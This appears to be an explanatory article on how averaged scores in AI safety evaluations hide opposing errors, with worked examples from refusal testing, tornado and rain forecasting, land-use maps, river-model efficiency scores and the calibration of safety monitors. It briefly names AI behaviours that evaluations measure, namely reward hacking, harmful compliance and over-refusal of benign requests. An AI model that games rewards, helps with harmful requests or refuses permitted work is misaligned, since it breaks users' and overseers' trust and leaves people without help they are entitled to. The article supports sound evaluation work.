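# How averages hide opposing failures in AI safety evaluations

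## What an average of test items keeps and what it loses

A safety evaluation tests how an AI system behaves in situations where it could cause harm. For example, it may test whether a chatbot explains how to build a weapon when a user asks, or whether the chatbot treats people of different backgrounds alike. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and outside researchers run them to compare models. Most evaluations of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, end in a single number computed over many test cases. It may be a refusal rate, an attack success rate, a bias score or the mean of a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases that many researchers share). This number can look good, or stay steady from one version of a model to the next, while the model makes opposite mistakes on different test cases. In some scores, mistakes in opposite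 directions offset each other.

### From test cases to one score

An item in an evaluation is one test case, such as a prompt or a task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for an item and "trial" for each attempt at it; many researchers call an attempt a run. One run per item usually provides little information, because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) might succeed on 90% of its attempts at one task and 50% at another. Each item therefore has its own failure probability, the chance that the model fails it on one run. Evaluators estimate this probability by running the item many times.

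A grader then marks each response as a pass or a fail. The grader may be code, a person or another language model. Code is fast and consistent, but it can fail a good answer that takes an unexpected form. A language model handles free-form answers better, but its verdicts vary and need to be checked against human judgment. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and fairly expensive. The evaluator combines the marks into one score, usually their mean.

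Many safety items test whether a model refuses the right requests. For example, it should decline to help with a crime but answer a question about chemistry homework. Harmful compliance is answering a request the model should refuse, and over-refusal is refusing one it should answer. In red-teaming, testers try to get the model to do something it should refuse. The attack success rate is the share of their attempts that succeed, or the share of targeted behaviours they manage to produce.

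Safety benchmarks often use the same metric name for different measurements. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that some attack success rates count every successful attack, while others count each strategy once or take severity into account. Refusal metrics give credit for refusing harmful requests in one benchmark and for answering safe ones in another. Most benchmarks, however, score each item as pass or fail. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) used the proportion of binary outcomes as their main or only metric.

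### One hundred prompts

Suppose an evaluator writes 100 prompts, 50 harmful ones that the model should refuse and 50 harmless ones that it should answer. Anthropic's guide advises teams to test both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not, because a team that tests only one side will optimise for that side. The model refuses 40 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones.

| | Should refuse | Should answer | Total |
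|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Model answers | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The refusal rate is 50%, exactly the target, yet the model is wrong on 20 prompts. Its 10 over-refusals push the rate up by ten points and its 10 harmful compliances pull it down by ten. In general, the refusal rate misses its target by

(over-refusals − harmful compliances) / number of prompts,

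so equal numbers of the two mistakes leave it on target however many there are. A model that decided by tossing a coin would also come out near 50%, with about 50 mistakes. A model that refused all the harmless prompts and answered all the harmful ones would score exactly 50% and be wrong every time.

Weather forecasters make this comparison with the frequency bias, which is the number of times they forecast an event divided by the number of times it occurred. A perfect score is 1. If a refusal counts as a forecast that the prompt is harmful, the model above gets 50/50, or 1. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists, works through an invented year of rain forecasts in which the forecaster predicted 120 rainy days and 105 occurred. The frequency bias is 1.14, which the guide describes as slight overforecasting. But the forecaster was wrong on 61 days, with 38 false alarms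 and 23 misses. The totals differ by only 15 because the misses offset most of the false alarms.

An evaluator who has sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless can report more than the overall refusal rate, and some developers do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (a system card is the document a developer publishes about a new model's testing) discusses the rate of harmless responses to harmful requests separately from the rate of over-refusals of benign ones, which amounts to reading the table one column at a time. A developer who tracks refusals in live use, where nobody has sorted the requests, sees only the row totals. That refusal rate can stay steady even if the model is answering more harmful requests and refusing more harmless ones.

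### Cancellation, dilution and noise

The example shows cancellation, in which errors or changes of opposite sign offset each other in an aggregate. It is easy to confuse with dilution, which involves no opposite error. In dilution, a failure concentrated in a few items looks small because the evaluator averages it with many passes. If a benchmark has 20 categories of 50 items each, a model that fails every item in one category and passes all the others scores 95%.

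The classic case of dilution comes from 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. Murphy (1996) reconstructed the figures in *The Finley Affair*. Of Finley's 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Tornadoes had occurred on only 51 occasions, and Finley had missed 23 of them. He had also raised 72 false alarms. Both kinds of mistake lowered his score, so neither hid the other, but they had little effect on it because he had also made 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado", most of them easy.

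The mix of items also affects the average score on a safety benchmark. On a set of 90 harmless prompts and 10 harmful ones, a model that never refuses gets 90%. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that permissive models score better when most items are safe, and cautious models score better when most are unsafe.

Real evaluations show dilution on a large scale. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 73.2% over 20 models and 10 domains, with scores in single domains ranging from 8.7% to 100%. The six best models each averaged above 83%, but none responded safely to most of the items on privacy and impersonation. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a similar pattern in multi-turn conversations. Across 13 models, the median gap between a model's overall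 mean and its mean on the two risk mechanisms it handled worst was 0.73 scale points. GLM-4-9B fell from 0.61 overall to −0.85 on those two. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, for reporting one attack success rate over very different categories of harm.

Splitting the results by category is the obvious remedy for dilution, and *Forecast verification* recommends it, but warns that each subset must hold enough cases to give trustworthy results. In small subsets, chance becomes another common source of misleading averages. Suppose a model has a failure probability of 20% on each of 100 items. It will fail 20 items on average, but the count from a single run has a standard deviation of 4 (the square root of 100 × 0.2 × 0.8). The difference between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of nearly 6, so a five-point rise in the score is weak evidence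 of improvement. According to Yu and colleagues, 89% of safety benchmarks use fixed, predefined data, and without a record of the sources of randomness, their users can hardly tell an improvement from noise.

More runs reduce this kind of noise but not cancellation or dilution. If the model in the example makes the same 20 mistakes every time, each of a thousand runs will give a refusal rate of 50%. Random variation can also look like cancellation. When an evaluator runs an unchanged model twice, some items will flip from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, in roughly equal numbers. A report of offsetting changes therefore has to show more of them than chance alone would produce.

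### Where errors can cancel

Errors cannot cancel out in a simple pass rate, because a failed item lowers the score whichever way the model went wrong, and no item can score higher than a pass to make up for it. If the grader marks the 100 responses right or wrong, the model gets 80%, and all 20 mistakes count against it. An attack success rate works the same way, since a failed attack cannot undo a successful one. Dilution can still make either number look better than it should.

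The pass rate loses the direction of the mistakes. A model whose 20 mistakes are all over-refusals gets 80%, the same as a model whose 20 mistakes are all harmful compliances. Few people would consider the two equally safe or equally useful. An even balance between the two kinds of mistake isn't always the right aim, either. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where the consequences of a missed event are so serious that deliberate overforecasting may be justified despite the false alarms. Anthropic made a comparable choice with Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model's cybersecurity abilities had grown, the company gave the classifiers that screen its use a wider safety margin and accepted that they would block some benign requests.

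For errors to cancel, one error has to raise the score and another has to lower it. That can happen in five places:

- A signed score, such as a bias score that counts answers favouring one group as positive and answers favouring another as negative, averages zero for an even-handed model and also for one with strong prejudices in both directions. (A refusal rate measured against a target belongs here.)
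- The difference between two models or conditions is zero when the second passes ten items that the first failed and fails ten that the first passed. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* cites 2026 research in which irrelevant context produced gains and losses on single items that largely cancelled in mean accuracy.
- A composite of opposed tests, such as the mean of a harmful-request score and an over-refusal score, can stay put while a model grows more permissive, because the model gains on one test what it loses on the other.
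- A forecast compared with outcomes can be right on average and wrong in every group: a model that gives itself a 70% chance on every task may succeed on 90% of the easy ones and 50% of an equal number of hard ones.
- A grader that errs both ways can wrongly pass ten responses, wrongly fail ten others, and leave the pass rate exactly where it should be.

When a grader scores the answers, the model's errors still all move the pass rate in the same direction, but the grader's errors can move it in either direction.

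### Why forecasters met the problem first

Weather services issue forecasts every day and soon have thousands of predictions to compare with outcomes. Each error has a direction, such as too warm or too cold, false alarm or miss, so the weakness of a single score shows up early. Gilbert's reply to Finley opened a decade of argument over better measures. By 1893 Wladimir Köppen had concluded that nobody could derive a single irreproachable number for the worth of a prediction. He described how the German marine observatory had instead, since 1886, tabulated its forecasts against the observed weather in well-defined categories. Murphy notes that later meteorologists largely overlooked these early papers and reinvented several of their measures under new names. Murphy and Robert Winkler argued in 1987 that the joint frequencies of forecasts and observations contain everything relevant to judging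 the forecasts.

The four inner cells of the 100-prompt table are joint frequencies of this kind. An evaluator can use them to compute the refusal rate, the pass rate and both error rates, but cannot recover the four cells from any one of those rates.

"Reliable" has three meanings in this area. To a forecaster, reliability is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. AI researchers call this calibration. In measurement, reliability often means repeatability, which is getting the same result when a test is repeated. Yu and colleagues call that property "precision" and distinguish it from accuracy, or closeness to the true value. In everyday speech, a reliable system is a dependable one, and Anthropic uses the word this way when writing about agents that serve customers. An agent that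 succeeds on 75% of its attempts has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

A system or test can have one of these properties without the others. A model that fails half its tasks, and predicts a 50% chance of success on each, is well calibrated but not dependable. A test whose grader makes the same ten mistakes every time may be perfectly repeatable. Using "reliable" only for dependability, and referring to "calibration" and "repeatability" by name, is clearest.

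## Signed, absolute and squared error

To see whether mistakes cancel, an evaluator has to give each one a sign. In the 100-prompt example, a refusal counts as 1 and an answer as 0, so the target is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The signed error on an item is the response's value minus the target, which is +1 for an over-refusal, −1 for a harmful compliance, and 0 for a correct response.

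The evaluator can average these errors as they stand, or drop their signs first, or square them first. If eᵢ is the signed error on item i and there are n items, then

- mean error = (1/n) Σ eᵢ
- mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|
- mean squared error = (1/n) Σ eᵢ²

The model made 10 errors of +1 and 10 of −1. Its mean error is (10 − 10)/100 = 0, the amount by which the refusal rate misses its target. Its mean absolute error is 20/100 = 0.20, which is one minus the pass rate. Its mean squared error is also 0.20, because 1 and −1 both square to 1.

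The absolute and squared versions always agree on pass/fail items, but they can differ on a finer scale. Suppose one grader's severity ratings for four responses are off by +1, +1, −1 and −1, and a second grader's are off by +2, −2, 0 and 0. Both graders have a mean error of 0 and a mean absolute error of 1. The mean squared error is 1 for the first grader and 2 for the second, because squaring gives large errors more weight.

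The order of averaging and taking absolute values also matters. If an evaluator first averages the signed errors within each topic, opposite errors in the same topic cancel before the signs are dropped. A model with one over-refusal and one harmful compliance on each of ten topics would have an average error of 0 on every topic, so the mean of the ten absolute values would also be 0.

### Overshoot and undershoot

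Let P be the sum of all the positive errors divided by n, and let N be the sum of the sizes of all the negative errors divided by n. P is the average overshoot and N the average undershoot. Then

mean error = P − N

mean absolute error = P + N

The size of the mean error is the larger of P and N minus the smaller. The mean absolute error is the larger plus the smaller. Subtracting one from the other leaves twice the smaller:

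mean absolute error − |mean error| = 2·min(P, N)

This is the part of the error that cancellation hides. In the example, P and N are both 0.10, so the hidden part is 0.20, the entire error. With 15 over-refusals and 5 harmful compliances, the mean error would be 0.10 and the hidden part 0.10. With 20 over-refusals and no harmful compliances, nothing would be hidden. In the year of rain forecasts from the previous section, the totals were off by 15 days, and the other 46 wrong days (twice the 23 misses) cancelled out.

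If an evaluator publishes both the mean error and the mean absolute error, readers can calculate P and N, which they can't do from either number alone. P is half the sum of the two numbers, and N is half their difference. For example, a mean error of +0.10 and a mean absolute error of 0.20 can only come from an overshoot of 0.15 and an undershoot of 0.05.

### The same split in maps

Geographers arrived at this split while checking simulated maps of land use. They compare each one with a map of the real land by counting the cells that differ. Pontius (2000), in *Quantification Error Versus Location Error in Comparison of Categorical Maps*, separated two reasons for a difference. The simulated map may have the wrong number of cells in a category, or the right number in the wrong places.

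His example was a model of new housing in the watershed of Ipswich, Massachusetts, between 1985 and 1991. The model predicted new housing on 8% of the land, but the real figure was 2%. It still got 91% of the cells right. Of the 9% that were wrong, 6 points came from predicting too much housing and 3 from putting it in the wrong places. By the identity above, false alarms covered about 7.5% of the land and misses about 1.5%. A map with no new housing would have been 98% correct, so a good deal of the 91% came from easy cells, as with Finley's tornado score.

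Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, called the two parts quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement. With two categories, quantity disagreement is the difference between the number of false alarms and the number of misses, as a share of all cells, which equals the size of the mean error. Allocation disagreement is twice the smaller of the two counts, as a share of all cells. Pontius, in *Component intensities to relate difference by category with difference overall*, explains that the count is doubled because each false alarm in this part pairs with a miss.

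Kappa, the target of their title, is a popular measure of agreement that corrects for chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). In the 100-prompt example, the observed agreement is 0.80 and the chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is 0.60. A model with 20 over-refusals and no harmful compliances also gets 0.60. In 2000, Pontius objected that kappa mixes the two kinds of error and proposed separate kappas for quantity and location. In 2011, he and Millones recommended dropping all forms of kappa. In *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment*, Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025) examined 200 articles that cited the 2011 paper. A quarter of them dropped kappa and reported the two disagreements, a quarter only dropped kappa, a quarter only reported the two disagreements, and a quarter did neither.

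Allocation disagreement does not matter for every purpose. Pontius's *Best Practices for Classification Accuracy Metrics* counts a map with the right totals in the wrong places as perfect for someone who only wants the totals. Similarly, a company that sends every refused request to a human reviewer needs to know how many refusals to expect. The mean error is the right measure for that, but it doesn't show whether the model refuses the right requests. Pontius's article on component intensities gives another example. China's policy is to keep its area of cropland constant, and the country can do so even if cropland turns into forest in some places and forest into cropland in others.

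With three or more categories, allocation disagreement has two parts, exchange and shift. Suppose a model can refuse, answer in part or answer in full. If it refuses ten prompts that deserved a partial answer and partly answers ten that it should have refused, the two categories have exchanged items. Pontius calls it shift if the model instead refuses ten prompts that deserved a partial answer, partly answers ten that deserved a full answer, and fully answers ten that it should have refused. All three totals are still right, although no two categories have exchanged items.

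A large exchange can reveal a flaw in the measurement. Pontius compared maps of a Massachusetts marsh from 2005 and 2013 and found that exchange made up 56% of the difference. Most of this exchange was between two species of cordgrass that are hard to tell apart from the air. Drainage ditches also seemed to have moved south, perhaps because the two images did not line up. In an evaluation, a large exchange between refusals and partial answers might likewise mean that the grader confuses the two.

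### Three parts of the squared error

Counts of misses and false alarms suit categories better than quantities such as river flow or a severity rating. *Components of information for multiple resolution comparison between maps* (Pontius, Thontteh and Chen, 2008) extended the split between quantity and location to maps of real values, using both absolute and squared error. Hydrologists more often start from the mean squared error and divide it into three parts.

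Write s for the model's values and o for the observed or target values. Their means are μs and μo, their standard deviations (with n in the denominator) are σs and σo, and r is the correlation between them. The mean of any set of squares is the square of the mean plus the variance, so

MSE = (μs − μo)² + variance of (s − o)

The variance of a difference is σs² + σo² − 2rσsσo. Adding and subtracting 2σsσo turns this into (σs − σo)² + 2σsσo(1 − r), and the result is

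MSE = (μs − μo)² + (σs − σo)² + 2σsσo(1 − r)

Gupta, Kling and colleagues presented this form for river models in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (2009). They credit Murphy, the historian of the Finley affair, with an earlier split from 1988, and Weglarczyk with another treatment in 1998. Murphy's split also had three parts, for correlation, conditional bias and unconditional bias. Gupta and colleagues rearranged the first two to give the spread of the values its own term.

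The table applies the formula to three models on the 100 prompts and adds the hidden part from the absolute error.

| Model | (μs − μo)² | (σs − σo)² | 2σsσo(1 − r) | MSE | 2·min(P, N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 over-refusals, 10 harmful compliances | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 over-refusals | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.158 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Refuses every prompt | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

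The first term, the squared bias, is zero whenever overshoot and undershoot balance. Squaring also removes the sign of the bias, so an evaluator cannot tell from this term whether the model refuses too much or too little.

The second term compares the spread of the two sets of values. On pass/fail items it adds no new information, because the refusal rate alone determines the standard deviation. On a graded scale it can reveal a common form of cancellation. Suppose the right severity ratings for five responses are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a cautious grader gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The grader rates the mild responses too high and the severe ones too low, and these errors cancel. The mean error is 0 and the correlation is 1, but the mean squared error is 0.5, all of it from the second term.

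The third term grows when the model's values fail to rise and fall with the targets. It accounts for all the error of the first model in the table, whose mistakes cancel completely. But it also accounts for most of the error of the second model, whose mistakes all go the same way and so don't cancel. A large third term therefore shows that the model gets individual items wrong, but an evaluator needs P and N to tell whether opposite mistakes have cancelled.

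### A score built from the parts

The usual score for river models is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE, which is 1 − MSE/σo². A perfect model gets 1. A model that always predicts the average observed flow gets 0. With α = σs/σo, and the bias measured in units of σo, the formula becomes

NSE = 2αr − α² − ((μs − μo)/σo)²

For a given correlation r, this expression is highest when α equals r. In practice, a river model's correlation is always below 1, so tuning the model for the best NSE tends to produce flows that vary too little, like the cautious grader's ratings. The predicted flows are too low during floods and too high during dry spells.

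Gupta and colleagues proposed a different way of combining the three parts, which they called the Kling–Gupta efficiency:

KGE = 1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

Here β is μs/μo, the ratio of mean simulated flow to mean observed flow. All three quantities are ideally 1, and the square root is the straight-line distance from that ideal point.

They tuned the same rainfall and runoff model twice in each of 49 Austrian river basins, once for NSE and once for KGE. The correlations were almost the same either way, but the model's spread was within 10% of the observed spread in only 18% of the basins when tuned for NSE, compared with all of them when tuned for KGE. In the Zaya River basin, NSE fell from 0.484 to 0.452 when they switched from tuning for NSE to tuning for KGE, even though the correlation improved from 0.714 to 0.733, α from 0.871 to 1.026 and β from 1.019 to 1.001.

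Errors of opposite sign can offset each other within two of KGE's three components, α and β, because each summarises a whole series before any comparison with the observations. Nobody scores refusals with KGE, but a small example with 10 harmful prompts and 90 harmless ones shows the effect. A model that refuses all the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones has a KGE of −0.11, mainly because it refuses twice as often as it should. If it also answers five of the harmful prompts, it makes 15 mistakes instead of 10, but its refusal rate drops from 20% to 15%, closer to the target of 10%, and its KGE rises to 0.14.

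### How a second mistake raised the score

Cinkus, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *When best is the enemy of good*, tested nine scores for this problem, among them NSE, KGE and six relatives of KGE. The ninth was the modified index of agreement, d₁, which sums absolute errors:

d₁ = 1 − Σ|s − o| / Σ(|s − μo| + |o − μo|)

They drew an artificial flood and repeated it to make a record of two floods. To imitate imperfect models, they multiplied each flood by a factor between about 0.44 and 2.29. With 361 factors for each flood, there were 130,321 combinations.

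Two simulations both underestimated the first flood by 25%. One matched the second flood exactly, while the other overestimated it by 20%. The simulation with one error is plainly better, but only NSE and d₁ ranked it higher. KGE and its six relatives all gave the simulation with two errors the better score.

The score rose because the second error offset most of the first error's effect on total volume. With one error, the total volume of water was 12.5% too low. The second error reduced the shortfall to 2.5%, so β rose from 0.88 to 0.98 and α from 0.89 to 1.01. The correlation worsened by much less, from 0.99 to 0.96. With these figures, the KGE is about 0.84 for the better simulation, which has one error, and 0.95 for the worse one, which has two. In terms of the identity, the average undershoot stayed at 12.5% of the observed volume while the average overshoot rose from 0 to 10%, so the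 mean absolute error nearly doubled, from 12.5% to 22.5%.

Across the whole set, whenever the first flood was too low, KGE and related metrics were highest for a simulation in which the second flood was too high, and vice versa. One of these metrics, the Liu mean efficiency, reached a perfect 1 for many simulations in which both floods were wrong.

Cinkus and colleagues then compared a neural network with a bucket-type model, which represents the ground as a set of connected stores of water, on one year of data from the Unica springs in Slovenia. They judged the neural network better overall, because the bucket model greatly overestimated several floods and was inaccurate in many dry periods. The network also had a lower sum of absolute errors, at 1,394 cubic metres against 1,611. But the bucket model's errors offset each other, so its β was 1, against 0.92 for the network, and its α was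 1.1, against 0.78. Of KGE's three components, the network was better only on correlation, at 0.95 against 0.92. The bucket model therefore scored higher on KGE and most of its variants. The network scored higher on NSE, the non-parametric KGE and, narrowly, d₁.

The table gives their verdict on how strongly opposite errors affect each score.

| Score | What it combines | Effect of opposite errors |
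|---|---|---|
| NSE (1970) | Squared error at each time step | None |
| d₁ | Absolute error at each time step | None |
| Modified KGE (2012) | β, r, relative spread (σ/μ) | Mild |
| Non-parametric KGE (2018) | β, rank correlation, shape of the sorted flows | Mild |
| Diagnostic efficiency (2021) | r, errors along the sorted flows | Mild |
| KGE (2009) | β, α, r | Moderate |
| KGE, 2021 version | Bias divided by σo, α, r | Moderate |
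| Least-squares combined efficiency (2022) | β, rα, r/α | Moderate |
| Liu mean efficiency (2020) | β, rα | Strong |

The real case proves less than the artificial one because Cinkus and colleagues deliberately picked a bucket simulation with marked counterbalancing errors. It shows that a realistic model can benefit from such errors, but not how often this happens. Which model is better also depends on what it is used for. The network underestimated the year's total flow by 8%, and a reservoir manager might care more about that than about the height of each flood.

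They recommend d₁, the modified KGE, the non-parametric KGE and the diagnostic efficiency. Of these four, only d₁ ranked the better simulation higher in both tests. NSE did too, but they leave it out because of other faults, such as its bias toward too little variation. They also suggest giving more weight to the correlation, an option in Gupta and colleagues' original proposal that modellers have almost never used. At the springs, KGE ranked the network higher once the correlation had four times the weight of the other parts, and the modified KGE did so at three times. These weights worked on a case where the researchers already knew which answer they wanted, and the experiment doesn't show that the same weights would suit another river.

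Going back to NSE also has a drawback. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) proved in *Kling-Gupta linear regression* that no method of fitting a model can maximise both NSE and KGE. Ordinary least squares gives the best NSE. Stretching its predictions around their mean until they vary as much as the observations do gives the best KGE, without changing the correlation or the mean. At a correlation of 0.6, the stretching raises KGE from 0.43 to 0.60 and lowers NSE from 0.36 to 0.20.

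Hodson, Over and Foks (2021), in *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, reject composite scores like KGE. They argue that such scores are inherently subjective and have no clear meaning even when their components do. They prefer to report the components of the mean squared error separately, as they did for three models at 1,021 river gauges across the United States. Their components include concepts such as season and variability, which can be combined, for instance into seasonal variability. Reporting components separately seems better for safety evaluations too, where the components are few and easy to read.

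### The limits of absolute error

The two floods illustrate one reason to use absolute error, which is that opposite errors cannot cancel when it is computed item by item. But absolute error omits much of the information an evaluator needs, including whether each error was too high or too low.

Like the pass rate, it has no direction. The remedy is cheap, since P and N come from the same data.

Mean absolute error doesn't show where the errors are, so correct answers elsewhere can still dilute a cluster of failures on one topic. When the items are pass/fail, it also counts a near miss the same as a large error. Pontius's *Best Practices* slides describe a model of land change in the United States that made more errors than correct predictions of change. Most of the error came from misplacing the change by no more than four kilometres, but a cell-by-cell comparison counts that the same as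 placing it on the opposite coast. Similarly, refusing a borderline question about explosives lowers a model's score as much as refusing a request for a cake recipe.

Mean absolute error also counts an over-refusal as much as a harmful compliance. Evaluators can change this by weighting P and N differently. If one harmful compliance is as bad as ten over-refusals, a model with ten of each has a weighted total of 110, one with 20 over-refusals has a total of 20, and one with 20 harmful compliances has a total of 200. All three have the same mean absolute error. The ten-to-one ratio is a judgment about harm that test data can't supply, so evaluators should report P and N next to any weighted total.

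All these measures assume that the targets are right. Pontius warns map-makers that their reference data may be so unreliable that "correct" and "error" lose their meaning. Prompt labels can be unreliable too. If someone labels a harmful prompt as harmless, a model that rightly refuses it gets an error of +1.

Chance also causes difficulty, because random differences tend to cancel in a signed average but not in an average of absolute values. If an evaluator runs the earlier model twice on 100 items, with a 20% probability of failure on each, on average 16 items will go from pass to fail and 16 from fail to pass. The expected mean difference is 0, but the expected mean absolute difference is 0.32, which is the noise floor of any instability metric built on absolute changes in single runs. Adding more items of the same kind brings the mean difference closer to 0 but leaves the mean absolute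 difference near 0.32.

Absolute error is also a poor way to score probabilities. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of failing a task. A forecaster who says 30% has an error of 0.7 when the model fails and 0.3 when it passes, for an average absolute error of 0.42. A forecaster who says 0% averages only 0.30, so absolute error favours the 0% forecast even though the true chance is 30%. With squared error, the averages are 0.21 for the 30% forecast and 0.30 for the 0% forecast. The Brier score is the mean squared error of probability forecasts.

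## Calibration and the errors it cannot see

Many results in AI evaluation are probabilities. A language model's answer may come with a stated confidence of 80%. A monitor, a program that screens a model's inputs or outputs for danger, may assign a 5% probability that a conversation contains a safety violation. A developer may predict that an agent will fail 20% of a certain kind of task. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) covers scores that predict hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), safety violations and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

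The usual check on all these probabilities is calibration, or how well they match the observed rates. But a monitor can pass this check while overstating the risk of some conversations and understating the risk of others.

### The Brier score and its three parts

G. W. Brier proposed his score for weather forecasts in 1950. If fᵢ is the stated probability for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

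Brier score = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster gets 0 and the worst possible forecaster gets 1. Someone who states f for an event with a true probability of q can expect a score of

(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot control q(1 − q), and (f − q)² is zero only when f equals q, so stating the true probability is always the best policy. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper.

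The score does not reveal why a forecaster did badly. To find out, an evaluator can group the forecasts by their stated value. Suppose the forecaster stated fₖ on nₖ occasions and the event happened on a share oₖ of them. Within this group the mean squared error is the square of the mean error plus the variance of the outcomes, or (fₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). Averaging over all the groups gives

Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + (1/n) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ)

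According to Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, F. Sanders reached this form in 1963, and Murphy published the version with three parts in 1973. It uses the law of total variance. If ō is the overall rate of the event, the total variance ō(1 − ō) is the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them. Replacing the last sum accordingly gives

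Brier score = (1/n) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/n) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

or calibration error − resolution + uncertainty. Calibration error is the gap between stated and observed rates. Resolution is higher when the groups have very different outcome rates, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

Suppose a monitor gives 50 conversations a risk of 10% and another 50 a risk of 50%. Ten of the low-risk conversations contain a violation (20%), and so do 20 of the high-risk ones (40%). The average stated risk and the overall violation rate are both 30%, because the monitor understates one group's risk by as much as it overstates the other's. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, call this "global balance" and note that it is a much weaker condition than calibration. The errors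 do appear in Murphy's split of the Brier score, which is the calibration error (0.01) minus the resolution (0.01) plus the uncertainty (0.21), or 0.21.

A monitor that gave all 100 conversations a risk of 30% would also score 0.21, with no calibration error and no resolution. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended Murphy's split to every strictly proper score and warned of ties like this one, and of reversals, because one forecaster's poor calibration can offset another's poor resolution. The first monitor is still more useful, because relabelling its 10% as 20% and its 50% as 40% improves its score to 0.20, while no relabelling can improve the constant monitor's score.

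*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2016) calculates the parts from this comparison. The calibration error is the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts, here 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01. The resolution is the score of a constant base-rate forecast minus the score of the recalibrated forecasts, also 0.21 − 0.20 = 0.01.

### Expected calibration error

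AI researchers often report a different number, the expected calibration error or ECE. They sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed rate in each bin. They then average the sizes of these gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) |o_b − f_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. The ECE is 0.10 if the two groups of conversations fall into separate bins, but 0 if the evaluator uses a single bin, because an overestimate and an underestimate in the same bin cancel, as opposite errors on the same topic did in the previous section.

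An uninformative forecast can also get a perfect ECE. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that always states the base rate, and *CALIBER* (2026) describes a language model that states its average accuracy for every question. The language model looks well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats the common criticism that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasts other than honest probabilities can also minimise it.

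Expected calibration error (ECE) can be especially misleading when failures are rare. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE when a model is usually right. Similarly, if 1% of conversations contain a violation, a safety monitor that gives every conversation a risk of 0% has an ECE of only 0.01, even though it misses every violation.

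*CALIBER* therefore reports ECE together with the Brier score and the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A constant forecast has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Two terms that bins leave out

Murphy's formula assumes that all the forecasts in a group have the same value. A monitor's scores can take any value between 0 and 1, so evaluators usually put similar scores in one bin and use their average. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the three parts then no longer have to add up to the Brier score. The full formula needs two more terms:

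- within-bin variance = (1/n) ΣΣ (fₖⱼ − f̄ₖ)²
- within-bin covariance = (2/n) ΣΣ (oₖⱼ − ōₖ)(fₖⱼ − f̄ₖ)

Here fₖⱼ and oₖⱼ are the forecast and the outcome of case j in bin k, and f̄ₖ and ōₖ are the bin's averages. The complete sum is

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − within-bin covariance

The variance term penalizes spread among the forecasts in a bin. The covariance term rewards that spread when forecasts within the bin are higher for cases where the event happened. Both terms are zero if every bin contains only one forecast value.

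If the evaluator puts all 100 conversations into one bin, calibration error and resolution both drop from 0.01 to 0. The within-bin variance and the within-bin covariance are both 0.04, so they offset each other. The original three parts still add up to the correct score of 0.21, although two of them are wrong, so checking the sum would not expose the mistake.

Stephenson and colleagues tested the formula on forecasts of sea surface temperature along the equatorial Pacific. Seven climate models had produced forecasts for 56 locations on 88 dates between 1980 and 2001, giving 4,928 cases. The event being forecast, an above-normal temperature, occurred in 2,456 of them. The Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into a few bins, the traditional three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score. The within-bin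 terms were substantial with five bins or fewer.

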